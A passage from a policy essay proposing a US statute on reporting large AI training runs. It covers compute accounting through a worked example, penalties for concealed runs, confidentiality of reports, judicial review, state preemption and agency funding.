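| July 9 | Provider A | Customer, project number and chip-hours | Unchanged |
| July 28 | Provider B | Customer, project number and chip-hours | Unchanged |
| September 1 | Developer | Final compute, holders of the weights, test results | 2.5 × 10^26 |
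| October 9 | Developer | Planned fine-tuning under the same project number | 3 × 10^26 |
| January 11, 2029 | Developer | Final fine-tuning compute and new test results | 3 × 10^26 |

The project number prevents double counting. Without it, an official who added the providers' shares to the developer's first notice would get 5 × 10^26, twice the real figure. Under the statute, officials would take the total only from the developer's reports and use the providers' reports to check it. If a different company did the fine-tuning, it would report its own 0.5 × 10^26 and cite the project number. Under the EU's one-third rule, that company would have nothing to report.

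The providers' reports also make it hard for a developer to understate the size of its run. Together, the two companies would bill for about 175 million chip-hours, enough for 6.2 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If the developer claimed to have used only 0.95 × 10^26, its chips would have averaged 15 percent of full speed. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent, so officials would have reason to question the claim.

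Now suppose the developer files nothing because it thinks hiding the run from competitors is worth $40 million. Provider A's report exposes the run on July 9, when the notice is 62 days late and the penalty can reach $62 million, which is more than the secrecy was worth. If providers had no duty to report, and the developer had only a 10 percent chance of being caught after a full year, the expected penalty would be $36.5 million, slightly less than the value of secrecy. A fine of $200,000, roughly the most that section 705 allows, would be trivial compared with that value even if discovery were certain.

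To avoid discovery through its cloud providers, the developer would have to split this run among at least six of them. Many of the largest developers could instead train in their own data centers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret frontier training is extremely unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That is probably right as long as the chance of being caught is good, so the cluster register and the whistleblower protections, which raise that chance, are worth having.

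Some developers might gain more than $62 million by not reporting a run, so the statute could let a judge suspend an unreported run until the developer files its notice. Leaving 94,000 rented chips idle would cost about $4.5 million a day. The judge's power should end when the notice arrives, or it would become a way to block training.

### Confidentiality and limits on use

A promise of secrecy should name the FOIA exemption it relies on and survive the rest of the law. Congress also has to decide about the developer's own copy. Protecting every underlying record would hide evidence from people whom a model had harmed, so the clause should protect only the report:

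> A report under this Act, including the submitter's copy, is exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5 and from discovery in civil cases. This protection does not cover the underlying records, and it continues even if any other part of this Act expires.

The statute should require an encrypted filing system and let officials share reports with states and allies that can give them equal protection.

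Developers would answer as vaguely as they dared if officials could use their reports for any purpose, but if officials were limited to statistical uses, they could not respond to a dangerous project. As a compromise, Congress could allow any use that protects national security or public safety but bar regulators from using a timely report as evidence for unrelated civil penalties. Developers will also want protection against another sudden export-control letter. Congress could require the Secretary to give a company written reasons before basing such a letter on its report, except in an emergency.

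### Judicial review

If Congress did not address judicial review in the statute, companies could challenge the agency's rules under the Administrative Procedure Act in different courts and for many years. Barring review would reduce delay, but it would push companies toward constitutional claims and make the law look more threatening. Congress could instead send all challenges to one appeals court and require companies to file them within 60 days after the agency issues a rule.

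A company should also be able to challenge an individual question in court before it faces a penalty, but it would still have to file the basic notice while the court decides. A clause making each question severable would keep the others in force if the court struck one down.

### Effect on state law

Developers have a fair complaint if several governments want the same form. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could also answer technical questions about compute differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. Yet none of that requires Congress to displace state safety laws. A narrow clause would do:

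> A state may not require a separate notice of a training run that a developer has reported under this Act. This Act does not otherwise limit state law.

The clause applies only to runs that a developer has reported, so it could not create a period when neither government receives notices.

### Funding and sunset

Annual appropriations keep the agency answerable to Congress, but a budget dispute could leave it without staff to read the reports. Fees are a steadier source of funding. A yearly fee of $500,000 from each of 15 companies would raise $7.5 million, three quarters of CAISI's current budget. The agency would then depend on the companies it oversees for funding, so Congress should set the fee in the statute rather than let the agency negotiate it.

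Because AI is changing so fast, Congress should revisit the reporting threshold and the list of questions, but it shouldn't let the whole duty lapse. It could make the duty permanent and require the Secretary to recommend changes every two years. Some members will want an expiry date because of the pace of change. If the bill can't pass without one, the date should fall in the spring, well away from the usual budget deadlines. The statute should also require developers to finish reporting any run they started before the law expired.
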